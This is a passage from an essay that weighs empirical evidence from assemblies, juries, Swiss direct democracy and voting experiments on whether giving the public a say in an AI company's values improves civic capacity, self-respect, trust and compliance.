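Mill might not have been very surprised, since he thought voting educates people mainly through the discussion around it. But he also thought this discussion reaches people because they have a vote, and Holbein and Rangel looked for such an effect before the election and found none.

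Mill could reply that people in these studies who just missed the voting age knew they could vote next time. He worried most about people with no prospect of a say, and comparing people born just before and just after the cutoff can't show what permanent exclusion does to them.

### Assemblies in Lisbon, Turku and Austria

Lisbon's city government launched its citizens' assembly in 2022. *Relatório de Avaliação Terceira Edição do Conselho de Cidadãos de Lisboa* (Carmo Duarte, Fernandes and Pereira, 2024) evaluates the third edition, in which 50 residents met on two Saturdays in April 2024 to discuss housing, immigration, health, homelessness and solidarity between generations. Experts and councillors contributed, and facilitators from outside the city government ran the sessions. The residents gave their proposals to the city, which was free to ignore them. The evaluators surveyed participants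 before and after the event and compared them with residents who had not been selected.

Afterward, participants thought the topics mattered more and felt they knew more about some of them, especially homelessness. Their external efficacy rose notably, as they became more inclined to believe that the city's decisions follow the majority's wishes. Their internal efficacy did not change.

*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* uses the random selection of participants as a natural experiment and reports the same pattern across two editions of the assembly. It also reports that participants became no better at recognising the challenges of making decisions collectively. The results on trust are less settled. An older abstract, *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, reports no effect on trust in institutions, while the newer one reports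 a rise in an exploratory analysis.

The rise in external efficacy may not be a gain in civic capacity. Participants were more divided over whether the assembly influences public decisions than over any other question the evaluation asked about the event. If the city later ignored their proposals, some of them would have become more confident in its responsiveness without good reason.

The averages that Värttö and colleagues published from the Turku study show the size of such changes. Participants received briefing material by post and then met online in 21 small groups, about half of which included city councillors. External efficacy rose by 0.06 on a four-point scale. The rise came almost entirely from the groups with councillors, though the final difference between the two kinds of group could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence in their ability to take part in politics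 rose by 0.01, which is effectively nothing.

Answers rose more, by 0.24, on a question about how familiar people were with urban planning and land use in Turku. The researchers count this as a gain in internal efficacy at the local level, but it may show only that people thought they had learned something. They also had no comparison group of residents who stayed away, and the event took place in May 2020, when the pandemic may have been changing people's views of government anyway.

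The Austrian assembly was a better test of Mill's argument because it came close to the conditions he wanted, with real responsibility, knowledgeable teachers and repeated meetings. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who thought the government was doing too little about wealth inequality, put up 25 million euros and let 50 residents decide how to give it away. They met for six weekends between March and June 2024 and heard from scholars, campaigners and practitioners. A legally binding trust guaranteed that their decisions would take effect.

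Disslbacher and colleagues compared the participants with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population. They surveyed people before the assembly, immediately after it and eight months later. Participants learned a lot about how wealth is distributed, and their views converged on specific tax proposals, such as a tax-free allowance of one million euros. But the assembly had no measurable effect on political efficacy or wider civic engagement.

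The researchers think this is because a private organiser with no ties to political institutions ran the assembly. They note that other studies found moderate gains in efficacy and engagement from assemblies with a formal mandate. If this explanation is right, the same could happen in an assembly that an AI company runs to help set AI values, since it would also be private. People might learn a great deal about the company's dilemmas without feeling any more able to influence public life.

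The difference may also lie partly in the method, because the studies with better results compared participants with population samples or matched groups, not with rejected volunteers. The Austrian volunteers were already more engaged than average, which left less room for improvement. With only 50 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, so their result is much weaker evidence of no effect than the precise null results for voting.

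### Jurors

Studying jury service reduces the problem of relying on volunteers, because courts summon people whether or not they want to serve. Jury service was also one of Mill's examples. Gastil and colleagues matched court records for 13,237 jurors in eight US counties with voting records, and found voting histories for 65% of them. The typical history covered about five years before the trial and five years after.

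Their comparison group was jurors whose trials ended before deliberations began, for example because the judge declared a mistrial or the two sides settled. These jurors had also sat on a jury but never had to reach a decision together.

The study found an effect among people who had voted in fewer than half of the elections open to them before serving on a criminal jury. Their turnout in later elections was about 4 percentage points higher if their jury reached a verdict, and about 7 points higher if it deadlocked on at least one charge. Each additional charge the jury considered added about 1 point.

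They found no effect for people who already voted often, or for anyone on a civil jury. Reserve jurors, who hear the evidence but don't join the deliberations, showed no clear gain either.

The gain for jurors who reached a verdict passes only a lenient statistical test, which would give a false positive about one time in ten when there was no real effect. The gain appears in only one of the four groups the researchers examined, although they had predicted it would be strongest there. They also excluded everyone with no record of voting from the main analysis, so the result does not cover the least engaged people.

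Turnout is also a narrow measure of what Mill had in mind. Gastil and colleagues interviewed 12 recent jurors to see whether they connected jury service with voting. Nine did at some point, and three never mentioned voting.

### How long effects last and whom they reach

Researchers have usually surveyed participants just after an event, when enthusiasm is probably highest. Kuyper (2018), in *The Instrumental Value of Deliberative Democracy*, found good evidence that deliberation increases people's knowledge, but knew of no study that had followed participants to see whether the knowledge lasted.

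In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of spillover from mini-publics, including both long-term effects on participants and effects on people who did not take part. A few findings were consistent enough to suggest that both occur, but they considered the evidence for most effects tentative because there was so little of it.

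Newer work has begun to fill the gap. Disslbacher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fishkin and colleagues among the studies that found increased efficacy or participation after deliberative events. James Fishkin is known for deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue with one another.

The evidence on people who do not take part is more contested. GSDRC's *Innovations in democratic governance*, a summary of an earlier review, concludes that only participants notice the benefits. Since participants are usually few, the case for benefits to individuals is much firmer than for benefits to democracy as a whole. But People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which draws on nearly 70 studies, claims "consistent evidence of positive spillover effects" on people who only learn about an assembly, including more trust in government and more willingness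 to engage in politics.

People Powered wrote its summary partly to help people advocate for assemblies, so van der Does and Jacquet's more cautious judgement seems safer to rely on, at least for research up to 2018. Trust and civic capacity are also different benefits, and an onlooker could gain one without the other.

The disagreement matters for AI value-setting. If a company with 100 million users invites 1,000 of them to an assembly, one user in 100,000 takes part. Even large gains for participants would then be small when averaged over everyone affected, unless onlookers benefit too.

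Some advocates of mini-publics would like to hold them often enough for every citizen to attend one in their lifetime. With 50 people in each, giving all 100 million users one turn would take two million mini-publics.

### Time, discussion and power

These cases differ in how long people spent, how much they discussed and how much they could decide.

| Case | Time spent | Power over the result | What rose | What did not |
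|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (Holbein and Rangel) | Minutes | A tiny share of a binding decision | Turnout itself | Political interest, knowledge, memberships |
| Turku (Värttö and colleagues) | One online event, plus reading | Advice to the city council | Familiarity with planning; external efficacy, slightly | General political confidence |
| Lisbon (Carmo Duarte and colleagues) | Two days | Advice to the city | Self-rated knowledge; external efficacy | Internal efficacy |
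| Austria (Disslbacher and colleagues) | Six weekends | Binding, over 25 million euros | Factual knowledge | Efficacy, civic engagement |
| Criminal juries (Gastil and colleagues) | The trial, plus hours of deliberation | Binding | Later turnout of infrequent voters | Later turnout of frequent voters |

Time alone does not explain the pattern. The Austrians spent far longer on their task than the Lisbon residents, yet only the Lisbon residents gained in external efficacy. Jurors who deadlocked deliberated for 9 hours on average, compared with 3.6 hours for those who reached full verdicts, and their turnout rose more. But deadlocked juries also tend to have harder cases, which may explain the larger rise. Kuyper describes a Danish study of a deliberative poll on joining the euro, in which early discussion added more to people's knowledge than later discussion did. If this holds elsewhere,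 people will learn less from a second weekend of discussion than from the first.

It is harder to tell whether people learn from discussion or from the information that comes with it. Assemblies provide both, along with moderators, surveys and often payment for participants, and Kuyper notes that researchers seldom separate these elements. He does cite a Finnish experiment in which groups that had to agree on a written statement weighed the alternatives more carefully and learned more.

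Reserve jurors hear the same evidence as other jurors but don't decide the verdict, much like the courtroom audience to which Mill compared people without a vote. Their later turnout did not clearly rise, which fits his view that people listen differently when they have to decide. But the whole sample included only 576 reserve jurors. Among infrequent voters who served at criminal trials, reserve jurors' estimated gain of about 2 percentage points is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the 4 points gained by jurors who reached a verdict.

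Power over the outcome doesn't seem to be enough either. The Austrians controlled a large sum of money and showed no gain in efficacy. Civil juries also make binding decisions, but serving on one had no clear effect on turnout. Gastil and colleagues had expected civil trials to have less effect, partly because they're about private, often technical disputes and partly because civil juries generally don't have to reach a consensus. The largest rise in turnout was among jurors who failed to agree. Perhaps people benefit from having to try to settle a public question together, whether or not they succeed.

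How engaged or informed participants already are may matter as much as how the exercise is designed. Jury service affected infrequent voters but not frequent ones. Kuyper also cites a study in which people learned more from deliberating on issues where their views were less established. The people who would gain most from an assembly are therefore probably the least likely to volunteer for one.

The Austrian organisers offered payment, interpreters and childcare, but still attracted people who were already engaged. An AI company can't compel reluctant citizens to attend, as a court can. Many people probably have few settled views about how an AI system should behave, so they may have a lot to learn. But those who accept a company's invitation are likely to have thought about it already.

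### Courses, information and other assemblies

If the aim is to increase people's knowledge, a course is the obvious substitute for an assembly. Disslbacher and colleagues argue that discussion adds something to information alone, because experiments that only gave people facts about inequality and taxation have usually had little effect on their policy preferences. Discussion may help people absorb facts that would otherwise make no impression on them.

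This is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it. It compared the participants with volunteers who were not selected and with members of the general public, and neither group attended a course of the same length. Reading a few facts in a survey is also a poor substitute for six weekends with experts. Good teaching includes discussion, so a seminar on AI ethics could offer much of what an assembly does, except the power to decide.

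Juries already bring ordinary people together to weigh evidence, with more power than a company is likely to give them. An assembly on another subject would be an even closer substitute for one on AI values. Participants learn about the particular topic they discuss, such as homelessness or wealth taxes, so an assembly on AI values would presumably teach them about AI values. But the more general gains that Theuwis and colleagues report, in reasoning skills and internal efficacy, come from mini-publics on many different subjects. These results give no reason to think AI values would be a better subject than a town's housing policy.

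External efficacy, the belief that an institution listens, is the exception because it is specific to each institution. Someone who comes to believe that Lisbon's city government listens has learned nothing about whether an AI company does. Only a company's own participation exercise could lead people to believe that the company listens, and that belief would be worth having only if it were true.

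Researchers could test directly whether other activities would produce the same benefits. They could randomly assign volunteers to help set an AI system's values, take a course on the same material without any say in the values, deliberate about another subject, or do nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show how much having a say contributes, and comparing the first and third would show whether the subject matters. Researchers would need several hundred people, since a group of 50 is too small to reveal modest effects, and would have to survey them again at least a year later.

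### How far the evidence supports Mill

The evidence is best for intellect among the qualities Mill expected public business to improve, as participants in mini-publics reliably learn about the issue they discuss. The jury study gives some support to his claim about energy, at least for people who were not very active before.

Participation has the least support as a way to teach virtue, the concern for others that Mill expected people to learn in his "school of public spirit". The closest result comes from Lisbon, where participants became no better at seeing why collective decisions are difficult. But two Saturdays may be too short to change anyone's character, and researchers have found knowledge and turnout easier to measure than concern for others.

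Mill thought that people gain more when they take part more often, but nearly all of these studies examine a single occasion. Even the six weekends in Austria were brief compared with the participation of the Athenians he described. Testing his stronger claim would require comparing people who spend decades in public roles with similar people who don't, and it is hard to imagine assigning people to those roles by lottery.

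An AI company deciding whether to consult the public now is usually considering a single event or a short series, so the studies of brief participation are the relevant ones. They suggest that participants will learn something, but that their general political confidence may not change. Most of the company's users will never be invited, and the evidence does not yet justify counting on any gain in civic capacity for them.

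## Self-respect as an effect of having a say

Most studies of assemblies and juries measure the effects on people who attend. Self-respect could increase for many more people, because knowing that they are entitled to a say might be enough, even if they never use it. If so, a company could benefit all its users by entitling them to a say in its AI's values.

### Self-respect, self-esteem and status

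Suppose a hospital changes a nurse's shifts without explanation. She thinks she would be hopeless at arguing in a staff meeting, but she writes to her manager because her plans matter to her and she thinks she deserves a reason. She has self-respect, a sense that her aims and judgement matter. She has less self-esteem, which means thinking well of one's abilities. Her status, or how other people regard and treat her, is low if the manager never replies.

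An outcome calculus can count self-respect and self-esteem, since both are states of mind. It can also count status in the sense of how others treat people, such as whether managers answer their letters. But "status" can mean the standing that rules confer, such as having the same vote as everyone else, and an instrumentalist has to leave that to proceduralists. Gains in status may cancel out in the sum for G, because one person often rises in other people's regard at someone else's expense, whereas one person's self-respect does not reduce anyone else's.

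Researchers usually measure self-esteem with questionnaires. In the best known, published by the sociologist Morris Rosenberg in 1965, people rate how far they agree with ten statements about themselves. Some statements are about ability, but one is about being a person of equal worth to others, so the total score mixes self-esteem with self-respect. A study of the effects of having a say would need to score the two separately. It could also observe self-respect in what people do, such as whether they ask for a reason when an office refuses their request. To measure status, researchers would have to question other people or count how often officials reply to letters from different groups.

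Internal efficacy, on which the studies of mini-publics disagree, is a narrow kind of self-esteem, confined to politics.

### Mill and Rawls on exclusion

In chapter 8 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill writes that everyone is degraded, "whether aware of it or not", when other people take unlimited power over his destiny without consulting him. A harm that someone is unaware of can't be a loss of felt self-respect, so Mill must be claiming at least partly that exclusion wrongs people. His point just before this, which Turner quotes, is more useful to an instrumentalist. Mill says that a person with no vote and no prospect of one will either be "a permanent malcontent" or feel that the general affairs of society are none of his business.

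The malcontent is angry because he thinks his opinion deserved a hearing, so his self-respect is intact. The person who withdraws may have stopped believing that his opinion deserves one. A survey of happiness could miss this loss of self-respect, because he might be content.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that people want whatever else they want, because without it nothing seems worth doing. He uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably to mean the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out.

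Rawls thinks people's sense of their own worth depends partly on how others treat them. He argues that in a just society, the public basis for self-respect is citizens' equal rights, not their incomes. If some citizens had less political liberty than others, the constitution would mark them as inferior, and they would feel it whenever they dealt with people who had more liberty.

As a causal claim, the argument is that unequal political rights lead people to see those with fewer rights as inferior. The people with fewer rights would notice this, think less of themselves, and then pursue their own aims with less conviction. Evidence could disprove any of these steps. People might pay little attention to who has which rights, for example, or those with fewer rights might dismiss their lower ranking as unfair.

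Rawls is concerned with citizens who can compare themselves with other citizens. A company that writes its AI's values alone excludes nearly everybody, so no user ranks below her neighbour. Consulting a few outsiders can create a ranking. Someone who finds Catholic clergy but nobody from her own tradition on Anthropic's list of reviewers can see an inequality, and she may be more bothered than if the company had consulted nobody.

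### Does unequal power insult people?

Instrumentalists reply that unequal power insults people only when it rests on the wrong grounds. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, justifies democracy purely by its consequences, so people have no independent claim to equal power. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a short summary of one of his later articles, simplifies his reply to those who think people's equality entitles them to an equal say. The reply is that people may be equal in some ways, but they differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they are willing to work at questions of justice. The reason to give everyone a say must therefore be instrumental, such as stopping corrupt elites from abusing their power.

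In *Arbitrary vs. Non-Arbitrary Grounds for Political Inequality* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), an extract from his book *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan says unequal power seems insulting because, for most of history, rulers shared out power on arbitrary or repugnant grounds, such as race, sex, religion or owning a house. He thinks competence is a different kind of ground. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, and that most countries should therefore limit the vote to people with enough political competence. He concedes that such a system seems open to reasonable objections of its own, but thinks it less unjust than giving everyone a vote.

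Mill accepted part of this reply. He thought only a fool would take offence at a better-informed person having more votes, since people defer to superior judgement in the rest of their lives. But he thought everyone has a right to feel insulted at being "made a nobody", with no vote at all. Turner points out that people often expect no say in things they know nothing about. If he emailed the manager of Manchester United with advice on the team for Saturday's match, he could hardly complain if the manager ignored it. Someone who accepts that she knows nothing about politics should then accept having no vote, and it is unclear why she should feel insulted.

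Turner's answer relies on the vote's other function, to inform the government of the voter's needs. The same distinction applies to AI. A user has little reason to take offence if engineers ignore her views on how to train a neural network. She has more reason if they ignore what she knows about how people in her town talk about death or marriage, because she is more competent than they are on that subject.

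The competence reply is about whether people ought to feel insulted, but the instrumentalist's sum for G depends on whether they do, and on what it does to them. Excluding people for incompetence could even do more harm than excluding them arbitrarily. A volunteer who loses a lottery for a seat in an assembly learns nothing about herself, and a person whom the law excludes because of his religion can at least tell himself that the law is stupid. But someone who fails an examination for the vote learns that the state considers her judgement too poor to count, and her neighbours learn it too.

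### Work, family and equal rights

People also get self-respect from many things besides politics. Rawls himself thought people first develop a sense of their own worth in the smaller associations they belong to, and that equal citizenship confirms it. A woman whose colleagues rely on her, whose friends seek her advice and whose country's courts treat her like anyone else will probably not think less of herself because an AI company didn't ask for her opinion.

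Any of these sources could substitute for a say over AI values. Kapelner (2021), in *Ruling together*, rejects instrumentalism partly because it makes democracy replaceable in this way. An instrumentalist who wants public input for the sake of people's self-respect has to accept this, and should prefer to spend the money on helping unemployed people back into work if that would do more for self-respect.

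But people have very unequal access to these other sources. Equal citizenship appeals to Rawls partly because it does not depend on having a good job or a happy family. Someone with neither may have the most to gain from a right to be heard, and an instrumentalist who gives extra weight to the worst off should count that gain for more. An assembly of volunteers is unlikely to include such people, but a right that everyone holds would benefit them if merely holding it were enough to support their self-respect.

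### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Switzerland offers a way to test that condition. Swiss citizens can force a public vote on a law by collecting enough signatures, but the number required and the time allowed differ among the 26 cantons, the states that make up the country. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, reported that people in cantons with stronger rights of this kind were more satisfied with their lives. They attributed this partly to laws that were closer to what voters wanted and partly to "procedural utility", the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made. Although it is called procedural, this satisfaction is an effect of participation, so an instrumentalist can count it.

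To separate the two parts, Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same cantonal laws but in nearly all cases cannot vote. They used more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings:

| | Cantons with weak rights | Cantons with strong rights | Difference |
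|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Resident foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |

If better laws benefit both groups equally, the foreigners' difference measures the value of the laws, and the citizens' extra gain of about 0.25 points comes from having the rights.

Frey and Stutzer then adjusted for age, health, income, language region and other differences between people. They scored each canton's rights on a scale from 1 to 6, with Geneva lowest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft highest at 5.69. Going from Geneva's score to Basel-Landschaft's raised a citizen's chance of being completely satisfied with life by about 9 percentage points more than a foreigner's. The gap between the top and bottom income groups was only 6.5 points. Neither turnout in national votes nor the number of cantonal votes made a detectable difference, so the benefit seemed to come from having the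 rights.

An effect like this could justify giving millions of people a say that few of them would use, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between citizens and foreigners passes only the same lenient statistical test as the jurors' gain in turnout, though the result was somewhat firmer when Frey and Stutzer also took actual participation into account. They also had to assume that foreigners benefit as much as citizens from the laws that citizens choose. If voters choose the taxes and schools that suit themselves, foreigners may benefit less, and the method would count that difference as procedural utility.

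The foreigners' ratings also bear on Mill's claim about exclusion. A foreigner in Basel-Landschaft is shut out of more decisions than one in Geneva, and her neighbours have more power than she does. If exclusion itself made people miserable, foreigners should be less satisfied in cantons where citizens have stronger rights, but their average satisfaction there is almost the same as elsewhere. Better laws in those cantons could be offsetting some of the harm. Foreigners also had some prospect of a vote, since they could apply for citizenship after 13 years of residence (Fischer, 2005, *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*).

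Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that direct democracy makes people more satisfied with their lives. Fischer followed 3,301 people from 2000 to 2002 and found no robust link. She also noted that the survey behind the earlier result deliberately oversampled elderly and poor people, and that the results can change considerably depending on whether researchers reweight the answers or drop the extra respondents. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), Sousa-Poza, Dorn, Fischer and colleagues found no robust relationship once they controlled for language, and no effect within language groups.

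Language matters because the German-speaking cantons tend to have the strongest rights. In *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) found a correlation of 0.82 between a canton's language and the strength of its rights. German speakers were also more satisfied with their lives and with Swiss democracy. With only 26 cantons, it is hard to tell whether the rights or the culture explains the higher satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer did adjust for language region, so differences in data and methods may also help explain why the later studies disagree with them.

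Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter used a 2006 survey of 5,565 people that asked separately about satisfaction with life and with how Swiss democracy works. None of their 12 models that adjusted for culture and wealth showed a substantial benefit for life satisfaction. Satisfaction with democracy was higher in cantons that held more votes, with a difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between 1 vote a year and 12. Swissinfo's *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used* reports the opposite, that having the means to take part matters more for this kind of satisfaction than using them.

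Two findings from the same survey give some reason to doubt that the vote is what makes people feel respected. Foreigners rated Swiss democracy almost half a point higher than citizens did, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors, though they may have been comparing it with the governments of the countries they came from. In Jura and Neuchâtel, the only cantons that let foreigners vote on cantonal matters, both citizens and foreigners were less satisfied with democracy than in the other cantons. But both cantons are French-speaking, and two are too few to prove much.

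None of these studies measured self-respect. A person's answer to a question about her life as a whole also reflects her health, marriage and income, so a real gain in self-respect might barely change it. The studies cannot rule out a gain in self-respect from having the right to a say, but they give an instrumentalist little reason to assume the gain is large.

### A distant user

Naledi, a hypothetical schoolteacher, lives in Lesotho, a country in southern Africa where no company trains large AI models. Her brother is about to marry, and by custom the two families will negotiate a payment to the bride's family. Naledi asks an AI assistant to help her uncles draft their opening letter. It replies in clumsy Sesotho, her first language, warns against treating women as property, and suggests that the couple decide for themselves.

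The company's default values seem to have been written with somebody else in mind. One such reply won't do much harm. But if she gets similar replies every week, she may start to apologise for her customs when she asks a question, or stop using the assistant. She may also blame her own way of asking, which would lower her self-esteem. Suppose the company has 100 million users, 200,000 of them in Lesotho, and is willing to offer her one of three things.

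It could hold an assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lottery from all its users. About two of them would be from Lesotho, and Naledi's chance of being chosen would be 1 in 100,000. If she were chosen, she could explain to people from many countries what the payment means to her family, and see them take it seriously. That might be memorable, but it could also be lonely if the others listened politely and then voted for the warning. The other member from Lesotho might agree with them, since people there disagree about the custom too. If Naledi weren't chosen, she would probably never hear about the assembly, and it would then do nothing for her self-respect.

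The company could instead give every user a vote on the default values. This comes closest to what Rawls had in mind, because everyone would have the same standing and know it. But users in Lesotho would cast 0.2% of the votes, and they would lose on any question where their customs were unfamiliar to most people. Naledi might take a loss as a clearer sign than the company's silence that other people think little of her way of life. Swiss voters share a country and a long history of voting together, which helps them accept losing, but people who use the same software have no such history.

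Finally, the company could let her adjust her own assistant. She could tell it how marriages work in her family and ask it to drop the warning, and its next reply would be different. I think this would do the most for her self-respect, because her own judgement would decide the matter at once and she wouldn't have to persuade strangers. My view also fits Pateman's finding that workers wanted control over their immediate jobs much more than a part in higher management.

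However, adjusting her own assistant would do little for her status, because nobody else would know about it. Her pupils' assistants and her bank's would still give the old warning. She would also have to correct a system that people elsewhere find satisfactory from the start, which could feel like a small humiliation. And the company would still decide how far the settings go. It might reasonably refuse to let her switch off advice that protects the bride.

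The power to adjust settings is a substitute for a say over the default values. If it does more for Naledi's self-respect than a seat or a vote would, then self-respect is a reason to offer users better settings but only a weak reason to involve them in choosing the defaults.

Her status gives her a better claim to a say, but over a smaller decision than the whole document. The company could set up a panel of 40 users from Lesotho with real authority over how the system handles Sesotho and local customs. Each user there would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a seat, 20 times the chance in the worldwide assembly. The panel's decisions would also affect her pupils and her bank, and its members would know more about the subject than the company's staff.

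## Trust and compliance as effects of having a say

A panel of 40 users from Lesotho could affect many people who aren't on it. Naledi's colleagues might trust the assistant more because their neighbours helped shape it, and accept its refusals more readily. Even a tiny gain per person could add up across the company's 200,000 users there. But trust and compliance, unlike self-respect, are not always good for the people who have them.

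### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

To trust a company is to expect it to act well when you cannot check. A company is trustworthy if it would in fact act well. People can trust a company that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is, just as a patient can follow a charming quack or ignore a good doctor because she is abrupt, and stay ill in either case. Trust is therefore a good outcome only when the company deserves it.

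Participatory effects do not depend on any change to the document, so they cannot make the system that follows it more trustworthy. Extra trust therefore adds to the sum for G only if people trusted the system too little before. If they already trusted it about as much as it deserved, more trust will lead some of them to rely on it when they should check. Someone who hears that ordinary people helped write an assistant's values may stop asking her doctor about her medicines, even though nobody at the public consultation checked whether the assistant gets doses right.

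Compliance means following a rule. It is enforced when people comply because they fear punishment or have no way to disobey, and willing when they comply because they agree with the rule or think that whoever made it had the right to.

For AI values, complying can mean accepting a system's limits, as when a user who gets a refusal does not try again by disguising the request as a short story. It can mean using the system as its developer intended, as when a pupil takes hints from a tutoring system instead of tricking it into writing her essay. It can also mean supporting rules that keep those limits in place, such as a law that holds every developer to them.

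A company can enforce many of an AI system's rules without users' goodwill. It can train the system to refuse a request, and a user who disagrees still gets the refusal. Goodwill matters when the system has to take people's word. For example, a pharmacist may need to ask an assistant which common medicines are fatal in combination, but someone who means harm could ask the same question and also claim to be a pharmacist. The system can answer her if nearly everyone tells the truth about such things. If many people lie, the company has to refuse her too or require everyone to prove their identity. Users' honesty therefore makes the system more useful to other honest users, but anyone who wants more than it allows can gain by lying.

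The value of compliance depends on how good the rule is. For example, if a company trained its AI system to hide evidence of the company's wrongdoing, users who got around this would be doing good.

### Tyler's claim and its critics

The best-known argument that having a say increases compliance comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In *Why People Obey the Law*, he argues that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, and that they regard authorities as legitimate when the authorities' procedures seem fair. Trinkner (2019) sets out the version that researchers apply to the police, in which officers' behaviour affects how fair people judge them to be. People who judge the police to be fair are more likely to see them as legitimate, and so more likely to obey the law.

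In this research, officers make decisions fairly if they let people speak, stay impartial and explain their reasons, and they treat people fairly if they show respect and concern and tell the truth. Only letting people speak gives them a say, and usually it is a say about their own case, not about what the law should be. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a decent appeal process for people whose accounts it has suspended. A company could offer that, along with honest explanations of its values, without letting anyone outside help write those values. So even if Tyler is right, companies have several substitutes for public input.

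Researchers dispute whether Tyler is right about the causes. People who think the police treated them fairly tend to regard the police as legitimate, and people who regard the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask about all of these at once. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that such studies cannot rule out reverse causation. As Trinkner explains their objection, believing that the police are legitimate may influence how fair people think officers are, and people's own obedience may influence both opinions. A driver who already respects the police may see a brisk traffic stop as businesslike, while one who despises them may see it as an insult. A survey of the two drivers would find the correlation Tyler predicts, even if the officer's manner had not changed either driver's opinion of the police.

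Nagin and Telep returned to the question in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020) and reached a similar conclusion about crime. They did find some encouraging newer evidence that training in fair procedure changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing along these lines improves people's opinion of the police. In *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (2020), Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith examined whether young offenders' sense of fair treatment came before or after their belief in police legitimacy. They concluded that it remains unclear whether fair policing builds legitimacy in that group, though they think it has many other good effects on cooperation and compliance.

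An AI company that surveyed its own users would have the same problem. Users who say the company listens may also be the ones who use its system as intended, but liking the company from the start could explain both. To find out whether having a say changes behavior, a researcher has to give some people a say and others none, keep the rule the same for both groups, and compare how they behave.

### A vote that a computer sometimes ignored

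Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, did this with 276 undergraduates at Brown University. The students played on computers in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student was paired with another member of the group, and each chose to cooperate or defect, though the two options had neutral labels. The points they earned depended on both choices, and 50 points were worth a dollar.

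| Your choice | Partner's choice | Your points | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, this is a prisoner's dilemma. You earn more by defecting whatever your partner does, but two defectors get 40 points each when they could have had 50. The students played ten rounds like this, and cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

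The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects on a cooperating partner. Cooperating then becomes the best reply to a cooperator, but defecting is still the best reply to a defector. The fine is therefore weak, and someone who cares only about points should cooperate only if she is about 94% sure her partner will too. Its success depends on what the players expect of one another.

After the tenth round, every student voted on whether to introduce the fine, and 53% voted for it. For each group, the computer then randomly selected whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it randomly selected whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether they would play with the fine and whether the votes had decided this, but not the vote count. Then they played ten more rounds.

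The overrides deal with selection bias. People who vote for a fine on defectors may already be more cooperative, and a group that adopts the fine will contain more of them. Because every student voted, including those whose votes the computer ignored, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs. These students differed only in whether the group's vote or the computer had decided those payoffs.

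These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote:

| | Fine, by the group's vote | Fine, by the computer | No fine, by the group's vote | No fine, by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated more, by 24 percentage points, when their group had chosen it. This gap lasted through all ten rounds, at between 20 and 32 points, though in three of them it was not statistically significant even by a lenient test. Among opponents, whether the group had chosen the fine made no difference at first. A few rounds later, opponents in groups that had chosen it cooperated more than opponents whose groups had the fine but had not chosen it, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. That gap closed after round 16. In groups without the fine, whether the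 group had made that decision itself had no clear effect on cooperation among supporters or opponents.

Dal Bó and colleagues also found that groups that voted the fine in cooperated 55 points more than groups that voted it down. They attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, about 4 to the groups' members being more cooperative to begin with, and the remaining 14 to having chosen the fine.

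Information from the vote could also explain the result. Students whose group adopted the fine knew that at least two members had wanted it, and might have expected more cooperation for that reason alone. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions in 2009 with 148 new students. The computer nearly always ignored the votes, but it told each group either that at least two members had supported the fine or that at most two had. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters who knew that at least two members had voted for it cooperated 62.5% of the time, still well below 82%. On these figures, the information explains only about a fifth of the effect.

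This is close to a pure participatory effect, because the rule was the same in both cases and people followed it more when they had chosen it. The study also measured what people did with money at stake, rather than what they said in a survey. But the fine's opponents did not respond to the vote in the same way, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the result extends beyond small groups to a state or nation.

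### Adding up numbers alone

In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) wanted a method that works when nobody knows how the people without a say would have voted. They also worried that having your vote ignored may affect you differently from never voting. If so, some of the 24-point gap could reflect discouragement among the students whose votes the computer overrode.

Their method corrects the averages. In the earlier data, supporters made up 75% of the people in groups that voted the fine in, but only 53% of voters overall. Weighting supporters and opponents by their overall shares puts cooperation at 61% in the groups that chose the fine, compared with 48% where the computer imposed it. If there were no real effect, a 13-point difference would arise by chance about one time in 25. The result is a little less certain without the 2009 sessions. This confirms the original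 finding, but it can't settle the worry about overridden votes, because every student in that data had voted.
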